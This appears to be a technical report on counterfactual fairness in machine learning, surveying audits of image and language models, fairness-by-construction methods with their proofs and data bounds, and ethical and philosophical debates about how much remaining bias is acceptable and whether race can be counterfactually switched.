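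They attribute this to hair length, which correlates with sex but stays the same in the edited photographs. When the penalty discourages the network from using features such as jawlines and facial hair, the network can rely on hair length instead. Editing only the hair length changed 15.3% of the ordinary network's predictions and 20.4% of the penalised network's. The researchers then trained a network to imitate the average of an ordinary network's outputs for the two versions of each photograph. Combined with the penalty, this reduced the difference in error rates to 13.2 points, with flips at 4.4% and accuracy at 93.1%.

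Comparing error rates can mislead if the groups appear in different kinds of examples. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, avoided this problem by testing four language models on 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven groups. All four had balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) above 0.95 on the full benchmark. Swapping only the group changed the verdict on 0.9% to 10.5% of the hateful templates, depending on the model. The worst model missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups.

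The models' explanations suggest a reason. In 22 of the 30 templates where that model missed the statement about women, it called the statement personal or said it did not target a group, but cited protected status when the same words were about someone else. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex did not close the gap. Most of the differences in false alarms, however, came from reclaimed slurs, which the benchmark includes for only some groups, and disappeared once the sentences were identical.

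### Language models trained for consistency

Language models that write free text are harder to audit, because two responses can give the same advice in different words. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. It labels 1,737 as invariant (the responses should match), 379 as dependent (the responses should differ) and 466 as agnostic (either is acceptable). This labelling applies the idea of asymmetric counterfactuals to open-ended questions.

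They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning on the invariant pairs. A separate reward model scored each response, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. Without a fairness term, training made the responses more helpful but widened the differences between groups. One cause was that the reward model scored a response slightly higher under the prompt it was written for, even if the response never mentioned race or gender. Training therefore rewarded the model for tailoring its answers to the group.

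The researchers tried four remedies, one of which, response matching, resembles a paired penalty. At each word, it penalises differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. It did well on tests with fixed answers but much worse in open-ended writing. In one example, the average difference per word was only 0.007, yet the model described a male change-management executive as a general manager and a female one as a champion of gender inclusion. Small differences accumulate over a long response. If each word had a 1% chance of differing, a 300-word response would have a 95% chance of at least one difference, and every later word depends on it.

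Of the four remedies, the best swapped the gendered or racial words in each response and compared the rewards of both groups' responses under the same prompt. Three language models acting as judges scored it highest, although their agreement was only modestly better than chance. All four slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. When the training data also included dependent prompts, the best remedy left the same gap in yes-or-no decisions as training without a remedy.

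One standard multiple-choice test of bias did not distinguish the methods. Even the model trained without a remedy looked unbiased on it, although its open-ended responses got worse by every measure.

### Why demographic parity cannot replace the audit

Demographic parity is a tempting substitute for counterfactual fairness because it is much easier to check. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two standards are equivalent. They take any predictor that satisfies parity and define its output as the person's background factor. A second predictor returns this factor. Since the factor does not depend on A, switching A leaves the prediction unchanged.

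The argument works only because Rosenblatt and Witter choose the causal model themselves. They acknowledge this, and also that parity need not imply counterfactual fairness if someone else specifies the model. Silva replies that the proof treats a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause. Calling a number a background factor does not show that it would stay the same if A were different.

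Silva's counterexample gives each person two potential values of X, one for each value of A, with correlation ρ. Toy models 1 and 2 are the cases ρ = 1 and ρ = −1, and neither data nor experiments can reveal ρ, just as they cannot separate those two models. The predictor X − A satisfies parity exactly for every ρ, but its gaps vary:

| ρ | Average gap of X − A | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
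| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.96 |
| 0 | 1.13 | 2.77 |
| −1 | 1.60 | 3.92 |

Parity can hold for an unfair predictor even when we know that model 1 is correct. The predictor A(X − A) equals −U in one group and U in the other. Both have a standard normal distribution, so parity holds, but switching A reverses the sign of everyone's prediction.

Rosenblatt and Witter also prove the converse, that counterfactual fairness implies parity if the background factors are independent of A. Kusner and colleagues had already given conditions for this in an appendix. The implication can fail when a predictor uses features that differ between the groups but that A did not cause. If the women in a dataset happen to be older than the men, a predictor based only on year of birth is counterfactually fair with respect to sex but violates parity.

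Parity is still useful as a quick test of the developer's assumptions, and Rosenblatt and Witter recommend using it this way. If the causal model implies that a fair predictor must satisfy parity, and the predictor clearly doesn't, either the predictor is unfair or the causal model is wrong. A predictor that passes still needs the rest of the audit, since X − A passes for every value of ρ in the table.

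## Methods that build in or certify counterfactual fairness

An audit can find bias that remains after training, but it can't rule out bias against people outside the audited sample. A developer who needs a guarantee can drop the penalty and build the predictor so that switching A cannot change its output, whatever weights training produces. Three constructions do this, and each has a short proof. The proofs assume the causal model is correct, so the predictor can still be unfair if the model is wrong.

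### Predicting only from what A does not affect

The simplest construction, from Kusner and colleagues, predicts only from variables that are not descendants of A. Switching A does not change these inputs, so the prediction stays the same.

The background factors U are not descendants of A either, so the predictor may use them, as X − A does in the toy model. With real data, however, modelers have to estimate U from features that A affects. *Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness* (2022) extends the rule to representations learned by an autoencoder, but its argument assumes "perfect representation learning". If the learned representation still contains effects of A, the rule no longer applies.

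### Combining both versions of a person

In many datasets, A affects nearly every feature, and the rule would exclude them all. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, keep these features but use them only in a form that is the same for both versions of a person:

1. Draw background factors u from their distribution given the person's record.
2. Use u and the causal model to generate the person's features under every other value of A.
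3. Put the real and generated features through a symmetric function, whose output does not depend on the order of its inputs. The average is one example.
4. Train an ordinary predictor on the result together with u.

For a given u, the causal model produces one set of features for each value of A. Switching A changes which set is observed and which are generated, but not the sets themselves. A symmetric function ignores the order of the sets, so the output it passes to the predictor doesn't change either. This holds for any predictor weights, so the developer can train for accuracy alone, with no penalty weight λ to choose.

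If the record determines U, the combined features contain no information that U lacks, but they can make that information easier to use. Suppose X = U³ + A in the toy model, and Y = X as before. The average of a person's two versions of X is U³. A linear predictor given this average has a mean squared error of 1, while the best linear predictor from U alone has an error of 7.

The proof assumes that step 1 would draw the same background factors from either version of the record, which can fail when the record leaves U uncertain. Suppose a school tests one group in mathematics and the other in languages, the two abilities are independent, and the predictor returns the mathematical ability drawn in step 1. For a student in the mathematics group with a very high result, the predictor returns that result. Had the student been in the other group, the record would contain only a language result,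 and step 1 would draw a mathematical ability at random, so the prediction would usually be much lower. The guarantee for a deployed predictor is therefore safest when the features and A determine U.

Zuo and colleagues also adapt the method for cases where only some effects of A are unfair. The developer keeps the features outside the unfair paths at their recorded values and generates counterfactuals only for the rest. In the earlier hiring example, an applicant's physical strength would stay fixed while their number of children changed.

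### Averaging the two predictions

*Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, combines predictions instead of features. The developer takes any trained predictor f, runs it on both versions of a person, and weights each prediction by that group's share of the population:

$$g(x,a)=p(a)\,f(x,a)+p(a')\,f(x',a').$$

Here x′ is the person's counterfactual under a′. If we start from x′, its counterfactual is x, so the formula adds the same two terms in the opposite order and the gap is zero however biased f is. The proof requires the true counterfactuals. It also requires each person to have exactly one, which is true if X and A determine U.

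If f is the most accurate predictor available, g is also the most accurate fair one. A fair predictor has to give both versions of a person the same number, and the number with the lowest expected squared error is the weighted average of their two expected outcomes. When U is independent of A, the extra squared error is

$$p(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\big[(m_1(U)-m_0(U))^2\big],$$

where p is one group's share of the population, and m₁ and m₀ are the expected outcomes in the two groups for someone with background factors U. In the toy model this is ½ × ½ × 2² = 1, the same cost as before.

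The weights matter when the groups differ in size. If 90% of people in the toy model had A = +1, the formula would return U + 0.8 for everyone. Compared with the biased predictor X, this would lower predictions by 0.2 for the larger group and raise them by 1.8 for the smaller group. The average squared error would fall to 0.36, because most people's predictions would barely change.

With an imperfect generator, the gap is no longer zero. Zhou and colleagues prove that if every generated counterfactual is within distance d of the true one, and f changes by at most C per unit change in the features, the average gap is at most C × d. For the toy generator that moves X by 1.6 instead of 2, the limit is 0.4, and averaging the two predictions of f = X gives exactly that gap. A very heavy penalty with the same generator left a gap of 0.46. Nobody can measure d on real data, so the bound can't certify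 a particular model.

An imperfect generator can also produce records unlike any in the training data, and f may be inaccurate on them. Zhou and colleagues suggest also training f on the generated records, each paired with the real person's outcome. On simulated law school records, this gave lower error and smaller gaps than the two other constructions. But in some of their simulations, adding the same error to every counterfactual made the plain average less fair than the other two.

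*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* compares all three constructions, using linear predictors and exact counterfactuals from an assumed causal model. The symmetric method here uses the average of the two versions. The figures are means over ten random splits of the data.

| Predictor | Law School, squared error | Law School, average gap | Simulation, squared error | Simulation, average gap |
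|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.758 | 0.723 | 0.377 | 1.219 |
| Background factors only | 0.829 | 0 | 1.112 | 0 |
| Symmetric features | 0.827 | 0 | 0.832 | 0 |
| Weighted predictions | 0.828 | 0 | 0.826 | 0 |

The choice between the constructions hardly matters on the law school records. The simulation is nonlinear, which probably explains why a linear predictor does so badly when it uses only the background factors, as in the example with U³.

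Methods that combine features or predictions have to compute a counterfactual for every new applicant, and methods that use the background factors have to infer them. A model trained with a penalty can make predictions without doing either.

### Fairness when the noise is drawn again

The guarantees described so far assume that the developer knows the causal model exactly. Generali Lince and colleagues assume somewhat less and prove a finite-sample bound. They divide the influences on a person's features into a latent variable V, such as a student's ability, and noise, such as a distracting neighbour during a homework assignment. They assume that V is independent of A and that the developer has a formula for recovering V from the features and A.

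The counterfactuals here keep V, switch A and draw new noise, whereas those earlier in this report also kept the person's own noise. With new noise, a person of ability v who switches to group a′ has the same distribution of predictions as the real members of group a′ with ability v, because the same equations produce both. Counterfactual fairness then amounts to demographic parity within each level of V, which an auditor who knows V can check on real people.

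This version of fairness compares distributions, so it can miss changes in individual predictions. If the noise is symmetric around zero, a predictor can pass by adding the noise to V in one group and subtracting it from V in the other. Yet when each person's noise is held fixed, switching A changes the prediction for everyone whose noise is not zero.

### Quantile averaging

Generali Lince and colleagues also derive the most accurate predictor that is fair in this sense. It adjusts the predictions of an existing model:

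1. Find the person's V.
2. Rank their prediction among members of their own group with the same V.
3. Look up the prediction at that rank in every group, again for the same V.
4. Return the average of these predictions, weighted by group size.

For example, suppose a model's predicted grades for students of a certain ability are spread evenly from 10 to 14 in one group and from 12 to 18 in the other. A student at the 75th percentile has a predicted grade of 13 in the first group and 16.5 in the second. If the groups are the same size, the method gives both students the average, 14.75. Without noise, each group would have only one prediction at each ability, and the method would reduce to the weighted average that Zhou and colleagues use.

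The researchers measure unfairness by how far each group's distribution of predictions lies from this average distribution. With two equal groups, unfairness is a quarter of the mean squared difference between the groups' predictions at the same rank and ability. Removing all unfairness from the most accurate predictor increases the squared error by the same amount.

A developer can also remove only part of the unfairness by mixing the original and corrected predictions. Giving the original prediction a weight of √α keeps a fraction α of the unfairness and adds (1 − √α)² times as much error as full fairness would. For example, keeping a quarter of the unfairness avoids three quarters of the error that full fairness would add. This matches the toy model's trade-off curve.

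### How much data the bound needs

Few people share exactly the same V, so in practice the method groups them into intervals of V and estimates the ranks within each interval. Wide intervals mix people of different abilities, while narrow ones leave too few people to estimate the ranks well. With the number of intervals that Generali Lince and colleagues recommend, they prove that with high probability

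$$\text{unfairness}\;\le\;40M^2\,\big(L\,K\log(2K)\big)^{1/3}\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Here n is the number of people whose records the method uses, K is the number of groups, and all predictions lie between −M and M. L is the limit on how quickly the distribution of predictions can change with V. The adjustment needs only records, not outcomes, so a developer can apply it to a model bought from someone else.

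With M = 1, L = 1 and two equal groups, two predictions can differ by at most 2, so the largest possible unfairness is 2²/4 = 1.

| People | Upper bound on unfairness |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4.4 |
| 2.6 million | 1.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.15 |
| 5.2 trillion | 0.01 |

With 20,000 people, roughly the size of the law school dataset, the bound is more than four times the largest possible value. It becomes informative only at about 2.6 million people.

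The rule for partial fairness has the same problem. It guarantees that unfairness stays within a chosen budget only if the budget is at least as large as the bound. With 20,000 people, the bound exceeds any meaningful budget, so the published algorithm applies the full correction.

Measured unfairness is far smaller than the bound, which suggests that the method works much better than the bound implies. In a simulation with 1,000 training cases, the method reduced unfairness from 0.3303 to 0.0005. In a test that varied the amount of data, unfairness was below 0.00001 at about 2,000 cases. It also stayed low when one group made up only about 5% of the data, but rose sharply for smaller groups. These are measurements on particular data, so they don't guarantee low unfairness on other data.

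A better proof could reduce the constant of 40, but Generali Lince and colleagues prove that no method can approach the best fair predictor faster than the n^(−1/3) rate in the worst case. At that rate, halving the error takes about eight times as much data. This limit applies to achieving fairness and accuracy together, since a constant predictor is perfectly fair without any data.

### When the latent variable contains A

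The theorem treats V as known, but a developer has to estimate it. Generali Lince and colleagues simulated two kinds of estimation error. When the error was random noise unrelated to A, unfairness stayed below 0.05. When they mixed the biased feature X into V, unfairness rose in proportion to the amount of X added before levelling off, and the predictor's error fell towards zero because the method was again returning the original biased predictions. A developer who saw only the falling error might mistake this for an improvement.

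They also compared three ways of estimating V for the law school records, with race as A. The figures below are fractions of the untreated model's unfairness, so 0.01 means that 1% remained.

| Source of V | Prediction error | Unfairness within levels of V | Violation of demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten causal model | 1.054 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 1.003 | 0.290 | 0.716 |
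| Autoencoder with a penalty on leakage | 1.027 | 0.014 | 0.010 |

The ordinary autoencoder also distorts the measurement, because the unfairness column uses the same estimate of V as the method. With this autoencoder, even the untreated model had a measured unfairness of only 0.0005. The parity violation in the last column is more informative. If V is independent of A, parity at every level of V implies parity overall, so the large remaining violation shows that V still contains information about race.

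The penalised autoencoder solves much of this problem by using an MMD penalty of weight 10. So a method that was supposed to replace a training penalty depends on another one, which is not guaranteed to remove all the leakage.

For the handwritten model, the researchers estimated each student's V from all the observed scores, including the first-year grade that the model has to predict. New applicants don't have that grade yet, so the reported accuracy and fairness may not carry over to admissions.

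### Why Zhou's method reaches a gap of zero

Generali Lince and colleagues compared their method with the weighted average on the law school data. They used the latent variable and exact counterfactuals from Zhou and colleagues' autoencoder. The last column is calculated with the person's noise held fixed, so it is the average counterfactual gap used in the rest of this report.

| Method | Prediction error | Unfairness with new noise | Average counterfactual gap |
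|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 1.032 | 0.002 | 0.136 |
| Latent variable only | 1.095 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Weighted average (Zhou) | 1.057 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Quantile averaging | 1.038 | 0.001 | 0.148 |

Quantile averaging halved the unfairness it targets, but the counterfactual gap rose slightly. The method gives a person the same prediction in both groups only if they keep their rank among people with the same V, and its definition of fairness does not require this. The latent variable was also highly clustered, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions.

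The paper attributes the zero in Zhou's row to "explicit loss penalties", but the published method has none. It averages a trained model's two predictions, and its optional extra training adds generated records without penalising differences between pairs. Zhou and colleagues also say that penalty methods lack formal guarantees. The averaging is enough to explain the zero, because it provably makes the gap zero for any f when the counterfactuals are exact, and this test treated the autoencoder's own counterfactuals as exact. The result is therefore no evidence that a penalty can remove the gap, and it would not hold for real students if the autoencoder were wrong about them.

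Generali Lince and colleagues say that the strict requirement severely reduces accuracy. In their table, the weighted average raises error by 2.4% over the untreated model, compared with 0.6% for quantile averaging. A developer who needs individual predictions to stay the same may well accept that difference.

### Guarantees for decisions, prediction sets and recommendations

Some methods described as "fair" or "counterfactual" guarantee something other than counterfactual fairness. *FETA* (Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi, 2022) requires a neural network to make the same decision for any two inputs that differ only in sensitive attributes. This holds the other features fixed, as Singh's measure does, so it still permits indirect effects of race or sex.

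At prediction time, FETA keeps a person's other features fixed, considers every combination of sensitive attributes and returns the majority decision. People with the same other features therefore get the same decision. This holds for every possible input, not just the cases in a dataset. A solver searches for combinations that change the decision, which is usually faster than trying them all.

The same search can improve training. For each training case, it takes the combinations that reverse the decision, picks the one that changes the network's output most, and adds the resulting record to the training data with the original label. The table shows the share of test cases for which some combination still reversed the decision.

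| Data | Ordinary network | After retraining | After retraining and voting | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, retraining and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 29.8% | 17.7% | 0% | 76.7% | 75.3% |
| Adult (newer version) | 89.4% | 15.3% | 0% | 81.6% | 79.5% |
| Law School | 41.2% | 7.6% | 0% | 82.7% | 84.1% |

Retraining removed many violations but did not guarantee that none remained, as Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge. It was still useful, because voting without retraining reduced accuracy on the Adult data to 73.2%.

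The vote can make a counterfactually fair rule unfair. Suppose a lender in the toy model approves everyone with X − A above 0. This is the same as approving everyone with U above 0, so switching A never matters. With X held fixed, though, the two values of A lead to different decisions whenever X is between −1 and 1. FETA's formula turns such ties into approvals, so the lender now approves everyone with X above −1. Switching A, and letting X change with it, then reverses the decision for 48% of people. (The published algorithm handles ties differently from the formula. It reverses both decisions, so they still disagree.)

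*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* deals with prediction sets, such as a range of likely grades. Conformal prediction scores how badly each possible outcome fits the model's prediction. It then uses a separate group of people with known outcomes to choose a cut-off, so that the prediction sets contain the true outcome at a chosen rate, such as 90%. To make the sets fair, the developer calculates each score under every value of A and combines the scores with a symmetric function. As with symmetric features, both versions of a person then have the same combined scores, so they get the same set.

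On the law school data, the ordinary method gave one range for a student and another for their counterfactual. On average, 40.5% of the values covered by either range appeared in only one of them. The symmetric scores reduced this share to 0 and kept coverage at 90%, but widened the average range from 2.85 to 3.11. With noisy counterfactuals, the share was 2.9%.

The fairness guarantee requires the right counterfactuals, but the coverage guarantee holds even if they are wrong, because it only requires the developer to calculate everyone's scores in the same way. Coverage is averaged over the population, so it can be lower in one group. The fair ranges also do not change the model's single best prediction, so an admissions office that ranks applicants by that prediction gains nothing from them. In the law school test, the prediction's average gap was still 0.723.

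In *COPF*, Li and Zou (2026) study systems that recommend new connections on a social network. They estimate how showing a user a possible connection changes whether it forms, and compare the average effect across groups. They do not ask what would happen if a user belonged to another group, so a system can pass their test without being counterfactually fair.

This question is easier to answer from data, because the platform can choose at random which connections to show and record the probabilities. Under further assumptions, including that showing one connection has only local effects on others, Li and Zou bound the difference between groups by

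$$\frac{2(\varepsilon+\beta)}{p}.$$

In this formula, ε is the largest average error that the audit finds in any group, β is a margin for sampling error, and p is the smallest group's share of the audited cases. If ε + β is 0.01 and the smallest group makes up 5% of the cases, the certificate allows the average effect of a recommendation to differ between groups by up to 0.4, or 40 percentage points in the chance that a connection forms.

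## Deciding how much remaining bias is acceptable

An audit may find that a model still treats some people differently because of their race or sex. Whether anyone should use such a model is a moral question, and the developer has partly answered it by choosing the training objective. A developer who trains with a penalty accepts some unequal treatment if it improves accuracy enough. Using a constraint instead reflects the view that each person is owed equal treatment, even if violating it would improve predictions for other people.

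### The penalty weight as a moral price

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a lender that approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 70%. Two models both have an average counterfactual gap of 0.01. In the first, every applicant has a gap of 0.01, and race affects hardly any decisions. In the second, 9,800 applicants have no gap and 200 have a gap of 0.5. The second model gives these 200 a 45% chance of repaying, so the lender refuses them. If they had been of another race, the model would have given them a 95% chance.

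A penalty on the average gap has the same value for these models. With squared error as the loss and λ = 1, training keeps the 200 large gaps if removing them would raise the average squared error by more than 0.01. The penalty weight sets how much increase in average loss training will accept to reduce the average gap by one unit, regardless of whose gaps shrink. Under the absolute penalty, one gap of 0.5 counts as much as 50 gaps of 0.01. If the gaps are squared, it counts as much as 2,500 of them, but a large enough gain in accuracy can still outweigh any one person's gap.

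*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues that fairness-accuracy trade-offs contain unexamined value judgements, including the assumption that we can measure the accuracy and fairness of decisions without considering their history. This assumption is a problem in the toy model because accuracy is measured against a historical score that includes the bias. When the developer lowers λ, part of the gain in accuracy comes from reproducing past discrimination more closely.

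### A cost or a claim

The best argument for weighing unfairness against accuracy is that inaccurate predictions also harm people. A lender that predicts badly refuses people who would have repaid and lends to people who will default. Some of these people will belong to the group that the fairness requirement is supposed to protect. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) makes this argument with an example about diabetes. Insisting on a constraint meant to help marginalised groups makes no sense if it leaves them worse off overall. The paper accepts that someone could value the constraint for its own sake, but argues that anyone who supports it should acknowledge the harm it does.

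The opposing view starts from what the lender owes each applicant. Castro's *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* applies the philosopher John Broome's theory, in which a person has a claim to a good when there is a reason to give it to them that rests on a duty owed to them. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. The 200 applicants can argue that the lender owed them equal consideration, and that predicting other people's repayments more accurately does not fulfill that duty.

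Broome thinks fairness can be outweighed. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to neither would satisfy their claims equally, but it would be wrong. The hospital should give the kidney to one of them, and it can choose by lottery so that each at least has an equal chance. By analogy, a lender with a strong reason to tolerate some large gaps still owes the affected applicants something, perhaps having a person review their applications.

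People also have a stronger claim against errors that harm them more. Castro notes that an innocent person has a stronger claim against being wrongly convicted of a crime than against wrongly losing a civil suit, since prison is worse than paying money. On this reasoning, the tolerance ε should be smaller for bail decisions than for small loans.

### Averaging over people

Russell and colleagues decided against averaging over causal models because an individual could still suffer a large violation. The same objection applies to their own penalty, which averages over people. Their rule for choosing λ leaves 5% of individuals unprotected. That would be 500 of the 10,000 applicants, enough to include all 200 in the loan example.

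The objection is stronger when it concerns people than when it concerns causal models. Rival causal models are guesses about the same world, so a large violation under an implausible model may never happen to anyone. The 200 applicants are real people, and if the causal model is right, all of them are denied a loan because of their race.

Someone who defends using averages could reply that each applicant had only a 2% risk of a large gap and benefited from the more accurate predictions. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck, Heitz and colleagues (2022) suggest a test that could be applied to this argument. A fairness constraint could specify the risks of misclassification that no group involved could reasonably reject.

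But 2% is the share of applicants with a large gap, and it may not be any individual's risk. Castro makes this point about group error rates. A deterministic system's output is fixed once it has a person's data, so each of the 200 applicants was certain to have a large gap. If they all live in the same district, they can reasonably reject a rule that always disadvantages people like them.

### Penalising the worst cases

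A developer can penalise the largest gap, or the average of the largest 2% of gaps, instead of the average gap over everyone. The table adds a third model to the two in the loan example.

| | Everyone has a gap of 0.01 | 200 people have 0.5, the rest 0 | Everyone has a gap of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Average of the largest 2% | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Largest gap | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

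Both worst-case measures detect the concentrated unfairness, but they also rate the third model as better than the second, although its average gap is 40 times as large. It is better to set a limit on every person's gap and, among models that meet it, penalise the average gap. A worst-case penalty with a finite λ does not enforce such a limit, because a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh the penalty on even the largest gap.

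Another option is to protect the worst-treated group. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) mentions minimax Pareto fairness, which defines group fairness by the worst case. A developer could calculate the average gap in each district and penalise the highest. One faulty counterfactual would affect the highest district average less than it would affect the largest individual gap, but that average could miss 200 people scattered across many districts.

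Someone contesting a refusal needs evidence about their own case. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) explains that one way to establish discrimination is to show that a person got a negative decision because of their group membership. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes testing for this by taking one application, neutralising the features that act as proxies for a protected attribute, and checking whether the decision changes. The test requires access to the hiring system but no causal model. It will miss bias that comes through proxies the auditor did not recognise.

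### Arguments for tolerating a gap

Heavily penalised models tend towards a constant, but exact fairness can itself require a nearly useless predictor. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives an example in which a university knows applicants' test scores, race and age, and age has no causal connection to race. Under a strict causal criterion, the university would have to admit students by age alone, which the paper calls a largely unintended consequence of the mathematics. The paper also finds that policies meeting such criteria are typically Pareto dominated, meaning another policy would serve one of the university's aims better without harming the others. This result does not cover the toy model, where each person has exactly one counterfactual and X − A is both fair and informative.

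A guarantee can also give false assurance if people dispute the causal model behind it. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) reports that the COMPAS risk score is counterfactually fair with respect to race. This result follows from the paper's causal graph, which has no path from race to the score. Once we accept the graph, no data can contradict the result. But in Russell and colleagues' causal models of COMPAS records, race affects the score directly. A defendant would learn from a certificate based on the first graph only that its issuer had assumed race does not affect the score.

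The same paper gives an example of more honest reporting by presenting the effect of age as ranges instead of single numbers. In one subgroup of defendants under 30, being over 30 would raise the score by between 0.03 and 0.37, and in another by between 0.01 and 0.25 (95% intervals). The ranges are wide but exclude zero, so a regulator learns that an effect exists under this graph and how uncertain its size is.

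A lender that publishes its gaps under two plausible causal models, and describes the people with the largest gaps, is more trustworthy than a lender that claims perfect fairness under one model. But publishing a gap does not justify it. The refused applicants still don't get loans, and the lender still has to give them a reason.

### Can race be switched?

All of this assumes that it makes sense to ask how the model would have treated the same person if they had been of another race. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that this question does not make sense if race is a social category created by slavery, segregation and other historical practices, because we then cannot change a person's race and keep the rest of the person the same. Isolating the effect of race would be like isolating the effect of being Germany instead of Uruguay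 after removing their history, institutions, culture and language.

She disputes the idea that we can detect discrimination by isolating the effect of race in this way. Her example is audit studies, including those in which researchers send employers matching applications that differ only in signs of race. Suppose a Black and a white applicant both list a high school diploma. Because segregation and neglect have made schools unequal, an employer may interpret the same diploma differently. Giving the Black applicant a diploma from a mostly white school would prompt other assumptions, so no choice of credentials is neutral.

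Kohler-Hausmann still thinks audit studies can reveal discrimination. They do so because we already believe that people with these credentials deserve equal treatment, given what race is in that society. Calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so detecting discrimination requires a moral theory as well as data.

This criticism applies most directly to measures that switch race and hold every other feature fixed. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) points out that in a segregated country, changing a loan applicant's race but not their zip code can produce a kind of applicant who rarely exists. The paper instead compares applicants with real people from the other group who have similar finances, but does not claim that these matches are true counterfactuals.

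A structural causal model avoids this problem by letting other features change with race. But it keeps the background factors U fixed, and someone has to decide which parts of a person belong in U. Any remaining gap therefore depends partly on a judgement about what makes two versions of someone the same person.

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) ask which theories of race allow a counterfactual to switch a person's race. Sceptics deny that races exist, so for them there is nothing to switch. Constructivists see race as a position in a social hierarchy, which Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt we can vary like an ordinary attribute. That leaves the view that race is a biological trait, which Kasirzadeh and Smart reject as scientifically outdated.

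Kusner and colleagues argued that experimenters can vary perceived race instead. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that this requires an account of what people perceive as race, and there is no agreed one. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) observe that researchers who study causal effects now mostly define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, and often equate this effect with "disparate treatment", a type of discrimination. If the two are equivalent, such studies could establish or discredit discrimination claims in court.

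These objections weaken a gap of zero as evidence of fairness more than they weaken a large gap as evidence of unfairness. If changing the name on a résumé changes the decision, the applicant has a complaint under any of these theories. But a model that ignores the name may still mark people down for having attended a neglected school.

Kasirzadeh and Smart want developers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted, which similarities between the actual and counterfactual versions of a person matter, and what harm these choices could cause. Without this information, readers cannot tell what a reported gap measures.

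### Changing a person's circumstances instead of their race

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich avoid switching race altogether. Loftus was one of the four researchers who introduced counterfactual fairness. In a 2023 workshop paper, *Counterfactual Fairness Without Modularity*, the three proposed backtracking counterfactual fairness. Modularity is the assumption that we can change one variable without affecting how the others arise, and it is doubtful for race. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, develop the idea in four steps:

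1. Infer each person's background factors from their record.
2. Keep race, and anything else the person could not change, as it is.
3. Draw new values for the factors they could change, and run the same causal equations.
4. Among the results that lead to approval, compare the groups on an "opportunity set", the features that the developer thinks represent opportunity. Do the same for refusals.

In the toy model, suppose people can change U but not A. The table shows the average U and X among the results that lead to approval.

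| Approval rule | U, group A = −1 | U, group A = +1 | X, group A = −1 | X, group A = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X above 0 | 1.53 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.29 |
| X − A above 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 1.80 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

If opportunity means ability, U, the method agrees with counterfactual fairness. Members of the first group need far more ability to pass under the biased rule, while X − A and the coin toss treat the groups alike. If opportunity includes the test result, X, every rule fails, even the coin toss, because the groups' test results differ before anyone makes a decision.

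Bynum and colleagues found the same with 5,000 law school records. When they included the LSAT score in the opportunity set, none of their four predictors passed, including one that guessed at random and one that was counterfactually fair. They conclude that fairness in such cases requires changing whatever made the scores unequal. A law school could reduce its counterfactual gap to zero and still have this problem, and retraining would not fix it.

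The method still depends on an untestable causal model. Under model 2, where U raises test results in one group and lowers them in the other, the rule "X − A above 0" approves people with high U in the first group and low U in the second. The average U of those approved is then 0.80 in the first group and −0.80 in the second, so the rule fails.

### Does counterfactual fairness secure equal opportunity?

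Even if the counterfactuals make sense and are correct, a gap of zero does not guarantee equal opportunity. Suppose a university prefers applicants whose schools taught calculus, and race has no effect on which school a child attends. The university's rule is counterfactually fair with respect to race, but it penalises children for something they could not choose.

A counterfactual gap can also be harmless. A hospital that tests aspiring interpreters on their Polish will favour people from Polish families, so switching an applicant's ethnicity could change the result. If every applicant had a real chance to take a free Polish course, it is hard to call the test unfair.

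Castro accepts that inferring fairness from counterfactual fairness requires a further premise about what people have a claim to. In his law school example, he assumes that a claim to a place depends only on ability and conscientiousness, but he offers this as a simplification, not a serious proposal. He adds that in some settings race or gender might itself be relevant to a person's claim. In such settings, a gap of zero would be the wrong target.

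He also argues that equally accurate systems can differ in how easily their wrong decisions could have been right. Suppose that a law school can judge applicants by the best two of three LSAT scores or by their parents' education, and that both methods make equally many mistakes. A good applicant who does badly on the tests could easily have done better on another day. Under the second method, a good applicant whose parents left school early would be rejected no matter how well the applicant did on the tests. Similarly, if the 200 refused borrowers have large gaps because of chance details of one application, they may succeed with the next, but if the gaps come from where they grew up, the lender will refuse them every time.
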